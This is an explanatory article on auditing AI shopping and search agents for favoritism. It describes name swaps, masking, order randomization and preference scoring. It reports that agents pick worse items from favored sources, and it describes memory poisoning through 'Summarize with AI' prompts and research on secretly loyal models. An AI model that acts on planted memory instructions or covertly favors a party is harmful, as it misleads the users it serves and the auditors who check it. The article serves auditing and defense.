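# Counterfactual input ablation: finding out whether an AI agent's preference for a product or party comes from its inputs or its weights

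## What can make an agent favor a product or party, and what removing an input can show

Counterfactual input ablation is a method for finding out why an AI agent keeps choosing one company, product, source or person over others. An agent here is a language model that acts for a user by searching, choosing among options and calling tools. The experimenter keeps the user's task the same, changes or removes one thing the agent reads, runs the task again and compares the choices. The aim is to tell whether the preference comes from something the agent read, such as a list that always has the same product on top, or from its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input.

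A shopping agent receives the same request for wireless headphones under 100 dollars in 100 runs and buys Brand A in 80 of them. Brand A's selection rate, the share of runs in which the agent chooses it, is 80%. This rate alone doesn't show that the agent favors Brand A. Brand A might make the best headphones at that price, in which case a good agent should buy them most of the time, or its listing might be in a good position on the page. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve models that shop, look for hotels and search for papers, raises both possibilities before presenting any measurements. Brand A counts as a favored party only if the agent chooses it more often than its merits explain.

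### From request to purchase

The agents in that study work in a fairly typical way. The model reads a system prompt containing the deployer's standing instructions, then the user's request, and writes a short search query. A search engine returns up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. The model reasons about them in writing, then selects some or searches again. It cannot open the pages, so the titles, snippets and addresses are all the evidence it has.

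Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a shopping agent that looks at a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with prices, ratings and badges. The agent buys one by calling a function named add_to_cart. This is a tool call, a structured message that other software carries out. Sometimes the agent must choose the tool itself, because several companies offer equally good weather or translation services. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, describe how this usually works. Software retrieves a short list of tools that match the request and inserts their descriptions into the prompt, then the model reasons and picks one.

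A model's context is everything it has read by the time it chooses, and the candidates are the options it chooses among (products, sources, tools or parties). The model also writes part of its own context. If it searches for "Brand A headphones", the results will be full of Brand A, and a preference for that brand will seem to come from the results. The weights then affect both the query and the selection. To study the selection alone, an experimenter can replay a saved list of results and allow no new searches, as Song and colleagues do in their controlled tests.

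### Inputs that could favor Brand A

The most obvious possible cause is the order in which products appear. Allouah and colleagues shuffled eight products at random and estimated how each position on the page affected the agent's choices. If Claude Sonnet 4 buys a product 4.5% of the time when it is in the bottom right corner, it buys the same product about five times as often when it is in the second or third column of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favors the first column. If a shop always puts Brand A in the position a model favors, the agent will choose Brand A more often, even if it has no preference among brands.

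An agent may also favor a product for its quality, or for what the page displays as quality, and small differences can have large effects. In the same experiments, raising a product's average rating by a tenth of a star increased its chance of being selected by GPT-4.1 from 10% to 20.3%. An "Overall Pick" badge from the platform increased the chance of selection by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 10% to 42.6%. So an 80% share for Brand A could reflect an advantage that a human shopper would barely notice.

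The wording of retrieved text can affect an agent's choice, apart from the facts the text contains. Allouah and colleagues told a second model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and reran the same trials. The rewrite had no significant effect in three quarters of the combinations of product category and buying model. In the rest the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. Wording also affects how agents choose among tools. A model's only information about a tool is the tool metadata: a name, a description and a parameter schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the descriptions and parameter descriptions of interchangeable tools with random text, and on average 45% of Gemini's selection share moved to different tools.

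The system prompt can favor a party openly, by instructing the agent to prefer a certain supplier, or indirectly, through a remark. Song and colleagues told five models in one sentence that a less favored retailer usually has low prices. This lowered the selection rate of the favored retailer's product by 7 to 23 points.

Memory is the input that a user is least likely to suspect. Many assistants store facts and preferences from one conversation and read them again in later ones. Microsoft (2026) reported on companies that exploit this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a ready-made prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses. The trick works better on some assistants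 than others, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported cases. Where it works, an assistant may favor Brand A's headphones in June because the shopper clicked a button on Brand A's blog in March.

Finally, the name itself can make an agent favor a product or party. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories, papers and product offers with the same meaning, and varied only the outlet, journal or shop named as the source. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favored some names over others. Position and wording are nuisances that an experimenter can remove, but the name is harder to handle, because an agent can only prefer a party if something identifies that party.

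### Weights and context in one expression

Write $w$ for the weights, $c$ for the context and

$$P_w(j \mid c)$$

for the probability that a model with weights $w$ chooses candidate $j$ after it has read $c$. The 80% in the headphone case is an estimate of $P_w(A \mid c)$ for one particular model and one particular context. Every run has both. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the 80% comes from the weights, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

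The statistical model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to their data shows how the two combine. Each product $j$ receives a score, and the scores of the eight products compete:

$$U_j = \beta \cdot x_j + \theta_j, \qquad P(j) = \frac{\exp(U_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} \exp(U_k)}$$

The numbers in $x_j$ describe the product's row, column, badges, price, rating and review count on the page, all of which are part of the context. The coefficients $\beta$ measure how strongly a model reacts to each of these. They are fitted separately for each model, so they roughly summarize its weights. The coefficient for the first column is 1.122 with GPT-4.1 and −0.297 with Claude Sonnet 4, which means that moving a product from the last column to the first triples its odds against an unmoved rival with GPT-4.1 and cuts them by about a quarter with Claude Sonnet 4. The term $\theta_j$ is a constant for each product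 that captures whatever the experiment did not vary, including the brand name, the picture and the wording of the title. Any preference a model had for Brand A would therefore be part of $\theta_j$, and this fit could not distinguish it from a preference for the photograph.

What does have an answer is a question about a difference. Keep the weights the same and take two contexts $c$ and $c'$ that are identical except in one respect:

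$$\Delta = P_w(A \mid c) - P_w(A \mid c')$$

If the contexts differ only in which listing is named "Brand A", and the agent's choices follow the name, then the weights respond to that name. Saying that a preference for a party comes "from the weights" can mean little more than this.

The opposite comparison, which keeps the context fixed and changes the weights, is also useful but less informative. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the preview version, Allouah and colleagues found that market shares shifted substantially on an unchanged catalog, and the model's favored row moved from the bottom to the top. The new weights must account for the change, but a brand that gained share may have done so only because of its position on the page.

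Even a genuine response to a name varies with the rest of the context. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when its name appeared on papers about health, but 19% when it appeared on papers about computer vision. Best Buy won 97% with electronics and 51% with groceries. Much of this variation is reasonable, since a medical journal is an unlikely place for a computer vision paper. But it also means that an auditor who measures a preference on headphones can't assume the result holds for toothpaste without testing it.

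### The name is an input too

A preference can disappear when an input is removed even if the preference comes from the weights. Suppose training has given a model's weights a disposition to buy Brand A wherever it appears. The disposition needs the words "Brand A", or some other sign of the brand, to act on. If "the brand" replaces every brand name, the agent will choose between two equal listings much as an impartial agent would. An experimenter who strips the context of everything suspicious, names included, and attributes only the remaining preference to the weights will then wrongly conclude that the inputs caused the preference for Brand A.

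Masking, which means hiding a name without replacing it, therefore cannot rule out the weights as a source of the preference. Song and colleagues hid the web addresses and source names in saved search results and later restored them. Restoring them raised the preference score of favored sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered that of disfavored ones by 5.9, and the direction was the same in all eleven models in this test. So the displayed source affects the choice, but it can do so only if the model's weights lead it to treat sources differently.

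If a preference follows the brand name when all else is equal, that is evidence that it comes from the weights. In a version of the headphone case with only two listings, X and Y, each appears first equally often, and the agent buys Brand A in 80% of runs when Brand A's name is on X. Swapping the names puts Brand A on Y. If the agent still buys listing X in 80% of runs, Brand A drops to 20%, and the listing explains the original figure. If Brand A stays at 80%, the name explains it. Real results tend to fall in between. If Brand A gets 50% after the swap, for example, Brand A and listing X each average 65% over the two assignments, so the name and the listing each add 15 points to an even split.

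Song and colleagues ran a name swap of this kind with all twelve models. In every domain, every model chose the same title and text more often when it was labeled with a favored source than with a disfavored one. The gap ranged from 2.5 points for Llama-4-Scout on hotels, too small to distinguish from zero, to 64.7 points for Llama-4-Maverick on shopping. This is strong evidence that weights can hold preferences about names, much stronger than a high selection rate in ordinary use.

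However, "all else" may include other text that favors a brand. Suppose the agent's memory contains the line "Brand A is a trusted source." Swapping names in the product list leaves that line unchanged, so the preference will follow the name from X to Y just as it would if it came from training. A system prompt or retrieved review that praises Brand A has the same effect. A swap is evidence that the preference comes from the weights only if the experimenter has first emptied the memory and neutralized the instructions and any other text that mentions the party. A preference that still follows the name after that is a residual preference.

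Training alone can produce a preference. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops, including Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products to pick the product that met more of the user's requirements. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time between products that met the requirements equally well. They chose it 25–29% of the time when its name was on the better product in only 20% of pairs, and about half the time when the split was even. The test prompts were the same in every case, with each product appearing under both names and in both positions, so only the weights differed.

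### Reading the outcomes

The headphone experiment can come out in four main ways.

| What happens to the preference for Brand A | What it points to | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It vanishes when the order is balanced | Brand A's usual place in the list | A weak preference for the name may be lost in the noise |
| It vanishes when the content is equalized | Differences in price, ratings or wording | The added facts may have silenced an assumption that the name set off |
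| It follows the name in a swap | A response to the name in the weights | Memory, instructions or retrieved text may praise Brand A |
| It survives masking of the name | Item differences left uncontrolled, or a style that the model recognizes | A further preference may exist that needs the name to show |

The second row needs care because, when a request sets a price limit and the listings give no price, models fill the gap from what they associate with the shop. One model reasoned that a product was probably cheap enough because it came from Walmart. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both listings, the favored retailer's selection rate fell in all five models, by 3 points in one and 28 in another. Making the content equal can therefore shrink a preference that the name triggered. Someone who sees the preference disappear at this step should still run the swap with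 the original gaps in place before deciding that the name was harmless.

Preferences that survive masking are the hardest to interpret. The two listings may still differ in some uncontrolled way that has nothing to do with the party, or the model may recognize the party without its name. For example, Song and colleagues print a rug listing in which "the website" replaces the shop's name, but the item number and the condition "New with tags" remain. Most people who have used eBay would guess where it came from, and a language model probably can too. Rewriting both listings in one common style helps to distinguish these explanations, because it removes the recognizable style but keeps the facts. Some preference may remain even then. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the names, descriptions and parameter descriptions of tools all at once, and the models still did not choose evenly. The paper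 attributes this to "residual, non-obvious priors", which leaves the cause mostly unexplained.

### What depends on the answer

The distinction matters because the repairs are different. If the inputs are at fault, the repair is to clean them. Microsoft, for example, advises users to delete any memories saved by their assistant that they do not recognize. Shuffling a list corrects a bias toward its top, but a preference for one provider, as Blankenstein and colleagues note, "requires deeper intervention". Retraining a model because of a poisoned memory would waste money because the new model would read the same entry. Deleting memories would not remove a preference in the weights.

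The remedy for a trained preference is to retrain or replace the model. Telling the model to be fair achieves little. Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favor any news source and found almost no improvement, and in some cases a stronger preference. Retraining can work. The three small models of Song and colleagues chose Amazon over rival shops in 54–63% of equal comparisons before training, and in 50–52% after training on data in which each shop had the better product equally often. A replacement model may well have the same preference, since the twelve models Khan and colleagues tested largely agreed on which sources to favor. An operator who can neither retrain nor replace the model may take the final choice away from it. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could do the job, then picked one at random. This evens out how often each tool is chosen without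 changing the weights.

The stakes are highest if somebody put the preference there on purpose. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. They call this actor the principal and give the examples of a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short notice of the paper, makes explicit that someone must have intentionally caused the model to serve the principal.

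A name swap can show that a model's choices favor a party because of its name, but that is only part of this definition. It can't show that anyone intended the preference or concealed it. In the experiment with invented shops, the training labels depended only on which product met more of the requirements. The models still came to prefer Kelto, and a swap would give the same result for them as for models that preferred Kelto because someone had paid for that preference.

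## Fixing the task and measuring the preference

To tell whether an agent chooses a party more often than the party's merits explain, an experimenter must first decide how often an agent without the preference would choose it. Three baselines are in use. If the options all do the same job, an impartial agent might choose each equally often. If they differ in quality, it might treat two items alike when both meet the same requirements. Or the experimenter can measure how far the suspect model departs from another model. These baselines can give different results for the same agent.

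### What has to stay the same

Whichever baseline is used, the task must stay constant between runs, including the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. When Blankenstein and colleagues reworded the system prompt, GPT-3.5 still concentrated on a few tools, but sometimes on different ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 lowered the model's overall bias from about 0.35 to 0.285 on the scale explained below. The weights must also stay constant. Some early results for DeepSeek varied strangely between repetitions because the provider had replaced the model without notice during the experiment, and the team had to rerun everything on one version.

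The requests themselves can favor a party. Blankenstein and colleagues had GPT-4 write requests that every tool in a group could answer. Where its drafts favored one vendor, for example by mentioning a feature only that vendor offers, the team switched to templates with blanks for details such as country and topic. They also read all 1,000 finished requests and removed any that favored a vendor.

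### Equal shares among interchangeable tools

Equal choice is a sensible baseline only if the options are interchangeable. To find such options, Blankenstein and colleagues took common tasks, such as weather forecasting and translation, and searched a large marketplace for the tools whose descriptions were most similar to each task. GPT-4 removed tools that could not do the job, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. This left ten groups of five tools. An agent with no preference should choose each tool in a group a fifth of the time.

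Total variation distance measures how far the agent is from doing so. If there are $K$ tools and $P_i$ is the selection rate of tool $i$, averaged over different orders of the list, then

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Suppose the five shares are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first is 0.4 above an equal share and the other four are each 0.1 below it, so $\delta = \frac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4$. This means 40% of the choices would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal. The maximum with five tools is 0.8, when one tool gets every choice. Average values for the seven models in the main comparison ranged from 0.249 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) to 0.370 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

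The distance doesn't identify the favorite. Two tools with 40% each and three that split the remaining 20% also give 0.4. The distance can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. An agent that picks each of five tools with equal probability has an average distance of about 0.24 after ten picks, and still about 0.04 after 500, the number of runs Blankenstein and colleagues used for each group.

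A more serious problem is that tools with the same function can differ in quality. One weather tool remained underused even after the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random pick among suitable tools, and they suspect that the model had trouble using it. Avoiding a tool for that reason is hardly favoritism. The baseline makes little sense for shops, because an agent that bought equally often from every shop, regardless of what each had in stock, would serve its user badly.

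### Matching items on what the user asked for

Song and colleagues therefore compare individual items that meet the same requirements. They took 4,822 requests from existing benchmarks: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels (including 572 copies of others with a new location) and 2,536 for scholarly papers. Twelve models searched the live web for each request, saw nine results on average, and could select as many as they liked.

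A separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, then judged every result against every requirement. For headphones, these might be "wireless", "noise-canceling" and "under 100 dollars". The judge read only the title and snippet, with web addresses and source names removed so that it could not favor listings from well-known shops. Two results from the same search form a matched pair if they meet exactly the same requirements. Headphones that are only wireless and under 100 dollars do not match headphones that are only wireless and noise-canceling, even though both meet two of the three requirements.

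To check the judge, two people labeled a sample of results the agents had selected. The table gives the share of individual requirements on which they agreed, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Domain | Results checked | Agreement, two humans | Agreement, judge and human | Alpha, two humans | Alpha, judge and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
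| Shopping | 375 | 86% | 88% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Accommodation | 375 | 86% | 89% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Scholarly search | 100 | 85% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.65 |

So the judge is about as reliable as a second person, but it still makes many errors. The results in the sample had about three requirements each. If disagreements are independent, 88% agreement on each requirement means that the judge and a human agree on all three only about two thirds of the time. A human would therefore judge many of the matched pairs not to match.

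Such errors can create an apparent preference even if the judge treats all sources alike. Suppose Walmart's results usually meet more requirements than Pinterest's. If the judge gives a Walmart result and a Pinterest result the same marks, it is more likely to have underrated the Walmart result or overrated the Pinterest one than the reverse. The Walmart result will therefore be better on average, and an impartial agent will select it more often. Song and colleagues find that sources whose results meet more requirements also do better in matched comparisons. Among the 20 most frequent sources per model, the correlation is 0.78 in shopping, 0.60 in accommodation and 0.68 in scholarly search. They suggest that models may have learned from a similar pattern in training, but imperfect matching could account for part of the correlation.

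Matching also doesn't account for merits that the request leaves out. A Facebook post and a Booking.com page may both describe a hotel with the right location and a pool, but the Facebook post is a worse place to book a room. All twelve models avoided Facebook in the hotel searches, and at least some of that avoidance seems reasonable.

### From comparisons to a preference score

The next step is to turn matched pairs into a number for each source. Song and colleagues showed the agent every list in all its rotations so that they could compare two items at the same position. An item wins a comparison if the agent selects it at that position but does not select the other item there. If the agent selects both or neither, the comparison is a tie. GPT-5.6-Luna alone produced 105,532 comparisons in shopping.

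The simplest summary is the percentage of comparisons each source wins. Khan and colleagues use this, and it works in their experiments because every source is compared with every other equally often. In live search, one shop may appear mostly beside Reddit threads and another mostly beside Amazon, and the first will win more often just because its rivals are weaker.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each source $s$ a rating $\beta_s$ and estimating all the ratings together. In the version with ties, the chances that source $i$ wins, that source $j$ wins and that they tie are in the proportions

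$$e^{\beta_i} \;:\; e^{\beta_j} \;:\; \nu\, e^{(\beta_i+\beta_j)/2}$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The ratings are shifted so that the average source has a rating of 0. The preference score is then the expected lead of a source over this average source:

$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu\, e^{\beta_s/2}}$$

For example, if $e^{\beta_s} = 4$ and $\nu = 5$, the proportions are 4 : 1 : 10. The agent selects only the item from source $s$ in 27% of comparisons, only the rival in 7%, and both or neither in 67%. The score is 3/15, or +20 percentage points.

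A score of zero means that a source does as well as the average rated source in the same domain. If that average includes many unattractive sources, such as social media pages, an ordinary shop will get a positive score even if the agent doesn't particularly favor it. A single rating per source is also a rough summary. The fitted model's implied results for pairs of sources correlate with the observed results at 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the agent and the domain.

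Song and colleagues refitted the model on 10,000 random resamples of the requests to see how stable each rating was. They labeled a source preferred or dispreferred if its rating differed reliably from zero after a correction for the number of sources tested. They labeled the others neutral, which may only mean that there was too little data to detect a preference.

Pairing twelve models with the four most frequent sources in each domain, twelve sources in all, gives 144 combinations. Of these, 110 received a preferred or dispreferred label, with median scores of +15 and −18 points respectively. The type of site doesn't explain the pattern, since all twelve models preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target, and ten preferred Booking.com while six avoided Expedia.

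### When the favored source has the worse item

A preference between equally good items may do the user little harm. To find out whether agents also pass over better items, Song and colleagues formed pairs in which one item met the same requirements as the other plus one more. An inversion occurs when the agent selects only the worse item. The inversion rate is the share of inversions among comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one item. If it selects only the worse item 17 times, only the better item 8 times and both items 40 times, the rate is 17/25, or 68%.

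That is the median rate when the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a dispreferred source. In the reverse case the median was 2%. Between two neutral sources it was 19%, which is a more useful baseline than zero because errors in judging and merits outside the list of requirements will always produce some inversions.

Dispreferred sources affected choices more than preferred sources did. In shopping, GPT-5.6-Luna had an inversion rate of 30% when the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a neutral source, compared with 78% when the worse item came from a neutral source and the better one from a dispreferred source.

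These figures don't isolate the effect of the source's name, because the labels and the inversion rates come from the same runs. If one shop's snippets are more detailed than its rivals', agents may select its items for that reason. The shop would then get a preferred label, and the same detail would help its worse items win. The gap between 68% and 2% is too large to ignore, but only a name swap can show how much of it the name causes.

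### Another model as the standard

A reference model takes the same test, and the experimenter knows or assumes that it lacks the suspected preference. The best candidate is an earlier version of the same model. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-detection tool, and the tool's selection rate rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The trained model chose the tool more than 20 times as often as before, but still less often than the 20% expected from an equal split among the five tools in its group. An auditor who suspects that training has changed the model therefore needs to compare it with the earlier version, because a comparison with the equal split would not reveal the increase.

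Outside auditors can rarely obtain the earlier version, so they may have to use another company's model, which could well have the same preference. Of the twelve most frequent sources in the study by Song and colleagues, ten were never preferred by one model and avoided by another. The pattern extends beyond shops and websites. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models from ten providers chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it. The median correlation between two models' rankings of question types was about 0.79. Subtracting one model's score from another's would remove most of a preference they share.

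A difference from the reference model doesn't prove that something is wrong, because ordinary differences in training can produce one. GPT-5.4-nano avoided Amazon, with a score of −6, while the other eleven models preferred it. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same version of Llama but tuned differently, and found markedly different source preferences.

### Why asking the model is a poor substitute

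Asking a model which shops it prefers would take much less work than observing its choices. Economists call the answer a stated preference, and what people actually choose a revealed preference. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to a general question, and its revealed preferences are inferred from the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations.

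Khan and colleagues measured models' direct and indirect preferences for the same sources. In the direct test, a model ranked two news outlets by their journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it chose between equivalent articles labeled with those outlets, and the researchers derived a ranking from its choices. How well the two rankings agreed varied widely between models and kinds of source. The direct answers also showed stronger preferences than the choices did. An auditor who relied on the direct answers would sometimes get even the direction of a preference wrong. When the researchers identified outlets only by their number of followers on X, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favor smaller accounts if asked directly, but gave more weight to larger ones when it chose between articles.

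Part of the disagreement comes from the way experimenters ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) had 24 models compare abstract values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then decide dilemmas between those values. When both parts allowed only two answers, the correlation between stated and revealed rankings was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the ranking then left out comparisons on which the model had no clear view. When the models could give these answers to the dilemmas as well, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forced choices can cause the same problem in a shopping test, because an agent that must pick one of two listings will produce a choice even if it has no real preference.

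Measuring a revealed preference also requires a choice with consequences. Wang and colleagues object that *Alignment Revisited* tested revealed preferences with hypothetical cases, such as a runaway trolley, where nothing depended on the model's answer. In their own experiments, each model had to carry out the task it picked. A shopping agent can be tested similarly by letting it search and select as it would for a user, which is how Song and colleagues obtained their preference scores. Their agents could select several items or none, so indifference could show up as a tie. In their name swap, however, the agent had to select exactly one of two listings, so a selection rate near 50% could mean either that it was indifferent or that it favored one source for some requests and the other for the rest.

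## Randomizing the order of options

An experimenter should randomize the order of the options before testing any other input, mostly because it is so easy. It doesn't require rewriting a listing, deciding whether two items are equally good, or changing the user's request. Skipping this step can also distort the results of every later one, because order can create an apparent preference or hide a real one.

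*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested the first possibility in a simulated market for AI agents, using three businesses that differed only in their place in the search results. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third one 57.1% of the time in searches for Mexican restaurants and 66.7% in searches for contractors. An agent with no preference for position would choose it a third of the time.

On real sites, position and quality tend to be correlated, since a booking site tries to put its most attractive hotels at the top. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) could study the effect of position on human customers because Expedia had ordered the hotels at random in about 30% of the search sessions. An auditor who controls what an AI agent sees can randomize the order in every session.

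A fixed order can just as easily hide a preference. If an agent nearly always takes the first option and Brand A is always listed fourth, Brand A's selection rate will be close to zero, however strongly the model responds to the brand's name.

### Permutation, shuffling and rotation

The most thorough approach is to run the task with the options in every possible order. Two options have two orders and five have 120, which is still few enough to run, but ten have 3,628,800. For longer lists, experimenters use only some of the orders, usually chosen by shuffling or rotation.

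Random shuffling draws a new order for each run. This changes each item's neighbors as well as its position, but balances positions only on average. In 20 shuffles of five tools, each tool comes first four times on average, but a given tool will come first seven or more times in about one in eleven such experiments. With hundreds of runs the imbalance is small, and a statistical model can correct for most of the rest.

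Cyclic rotation moves the top item to the bottom of the list and repeats this until the original order returns. With ten options, this takes only ten runs, and each option appears in each position exactly once. Blankenstein and colleagues ran every request five times, once for each rotation of their five tools.

Rotation can bias the results because items mostly keep their neighbors. Item B directly follows A in four of the five rotations of A, B, C, D, E. If A is an overpriced pair of headphones that makes the next pair look cheap, B benefits in all four, and the balanced results will show a preference for B that has nothing to do with its name or position. Blankenstein and colleagues compared rotations with random orders and got very similar results, so neighbors probably mattered little for their tools. Neighbors may matter more in a shop, where the listings show prices.

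With an even number of options, an experimenter can also balance which option directly follows which, without extra runs. For four options, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each option in each position once and directly after every other option once. Statisticians call this a Williams design.

Labels can cause a similar problem. If the prompt letters the options A to E from top to bottom, a model that favors the letter A will look like one that favors the top of the list. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, planned to separate the two effects using the probabilities that models assign to each letter, but none of the models returned usable probabilities. An auditor who only wants to know about Brand A doesn't need to separate them, provided that Brand A appears under every letter and in every position equally often.

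The order in which proposals arrive can matter even more than the order in which options are listed. In *Magentic Marketplace*, businesses also sent proposals to the buying agent, and responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time. To remove this advantage, the experimenter would have to hold the proposals back and deliver them in a random order, because shuffling the search results does not remove it.

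### Separating position from product

Averages over balanced orders show whether an agent chooses one product more often than another. Researchers often fit a conditional logit model to measure position and product effects separately. The scoring formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted to their shopping data is one such model.

With only products and slots to consider, the score of product $j$ in slot $s(j)$ is

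$$U_j = \theta_j + \gamma_{s(j)} + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the product's constant, as before, $\gamma_{s(j)}$ is a constant for the slot, and $\varepsilon_j$ is a random number, new in every run, that stands for everything else. The agent takes the product with the highest score.

Let $V_j = \theta_j + \gamma_{s(j)}$ be the part of the score that is not random. The model assumes that the random numbers are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, in which the chance of a number below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. If product $j$ draws the number $x$, it wins when every rival $k$ draws a number below $V_j - V_k + x$. Multiplying these chances and integrating over all values of $x$ gives

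$$P(j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_k e^{V_k - V_j}\Big)\,dx = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{V_k - V_j}} = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

The main reason for choosing this distribution is that the integral has such a simple answer. For two products in the same list, all the other products cancel out of the ratio:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (\gamma_{s(A)} - \gamma_{s(B)})$$

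Suppose A and B are the only products. The agent buys A in 90% of runs when A is listed first (odds of 9 to 1) and in 50% when B is first (odds of 1 to 1). Swapping the products reverses the sign of the slot term and leaves the product term unchanged. The only solution is that A's own appeal and the first slot each multiply A's odds by 3. The odds are then 3 × 3 = 9 with A first and 3 ÷ 3 = 1 with A second.

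If the shop had always listed A first, the auditor would know only that the product and position effects add up to 9. The whole effect could come from the product, from its position, or from a mix of the two. More data collected in the same order would not separate them.

With more products and slots, a computer searches for the constants that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between constants affect the choices, so the experimenter sets the constants for one product and one slot to zero and measures the others against them.

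Allouah and colleagues generated 500 scenarios for each product category. In each scenario they shuffled the eight products and randomized their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Products in the top row were therefore no cheaper or better rated, on average, than products in the bottom row.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for the top row relative to the bottom row is 1.224. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top therefore multiplies its odds against an unmoved rival by $e^{1.224}$, or about 3.4. The standard error of 0.046 gives this multiplier a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1 to 3.7. If all eight products were identical, 77% of purchases would go to the top row. The same calculation gives 74% for GPT-4.1 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

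With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a product in the top row could cost roughly twice as much as in the bottom row and still sell equally well, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it could cost only about 17% more.

### How much position effects vary

Those three models were tested in the first round, in August 2025. They saw a screenshot, so their position effects might have come from the way models process images. To check, Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a text-only list that gave each product's title, price, rating and badges. Position still affected the models' choices, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoring the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoring the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference in either format.

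The team later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the successors available in December 2025. These models did better on simple tasks with one clearly best product, but strong position effects remained. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Agent Visibility Is Model-Dependent*, a marketing site's summary of the results, the slot GPT-4.1 favored most was the one GPT-5.1 favored least. An auditor therefore can't use an old model's coefficients to correct a new model's choices.

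MIT Media Lab researchers, who tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping experiments, also name option order as one of the main influences on agents' choices. The size of the effect varies by model. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, models on average recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was in the second slot than when it was in the first, and 3.7 points less often when it was in the fifth. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had a first-slot advantage of about 26 points. The average obscures this difference, so experimenters need to measure position effects for each model separately.

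### Opening a listing and choosing it

Allouah and colleagues showed their agents all eight products at once. On many sites, an agent has to open a listing to see the details, so position can affect both which listings it opens and which of those it chooses. If an agent buys only what it has opened, then

$$P(\text{buy}) = P(\text{open}) \times P(\text{buy} \mid \text{open})$$

Suppose an agent opens Brand A's listing in 90% of sessions when the listing is at the top and in 60% when it is in the middle. In either position, the agent buys Brand A in 30% of the sessions in which it opens the listing. Brand A's selection rate is then 27% at the top and 18% in the middle, although position has no effect once the agent has read the listing. A model fitted only to purchases would combine the two stages, opening and buying.

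In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) examined both stages in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did. Both were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller for the agents. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, unlike people. This matches the "lost in the middle" pattern, in which language models use information in the middle of a long text less than information near its ends.

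Wadi and Ma found that position had a smaller effect on which listings agents inspected than on which ones people inspected. In the MIT Media Lab experiments, which measured which product the agent or person chose, humans were far less sensitive than agents to signals such as order, ratings and price. Both results could be true, because agents may look further down a list than people do and still give position more weight when they choose.

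Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that showed it. An auditor should run the test at the reasoning effort users get, because a cheaper test at low effort could show a position effect that users would rarely encounter. The auditor should also record both which listings the agent opens and what it buys.

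### When position hides everything else

Blankenstein and colleagues give each model a provider score and a position score. The provider score is the total variation distance between how often the model chooses each tool and an equal split. The position score is the same measure applied to how often the model chooses each place in the list.

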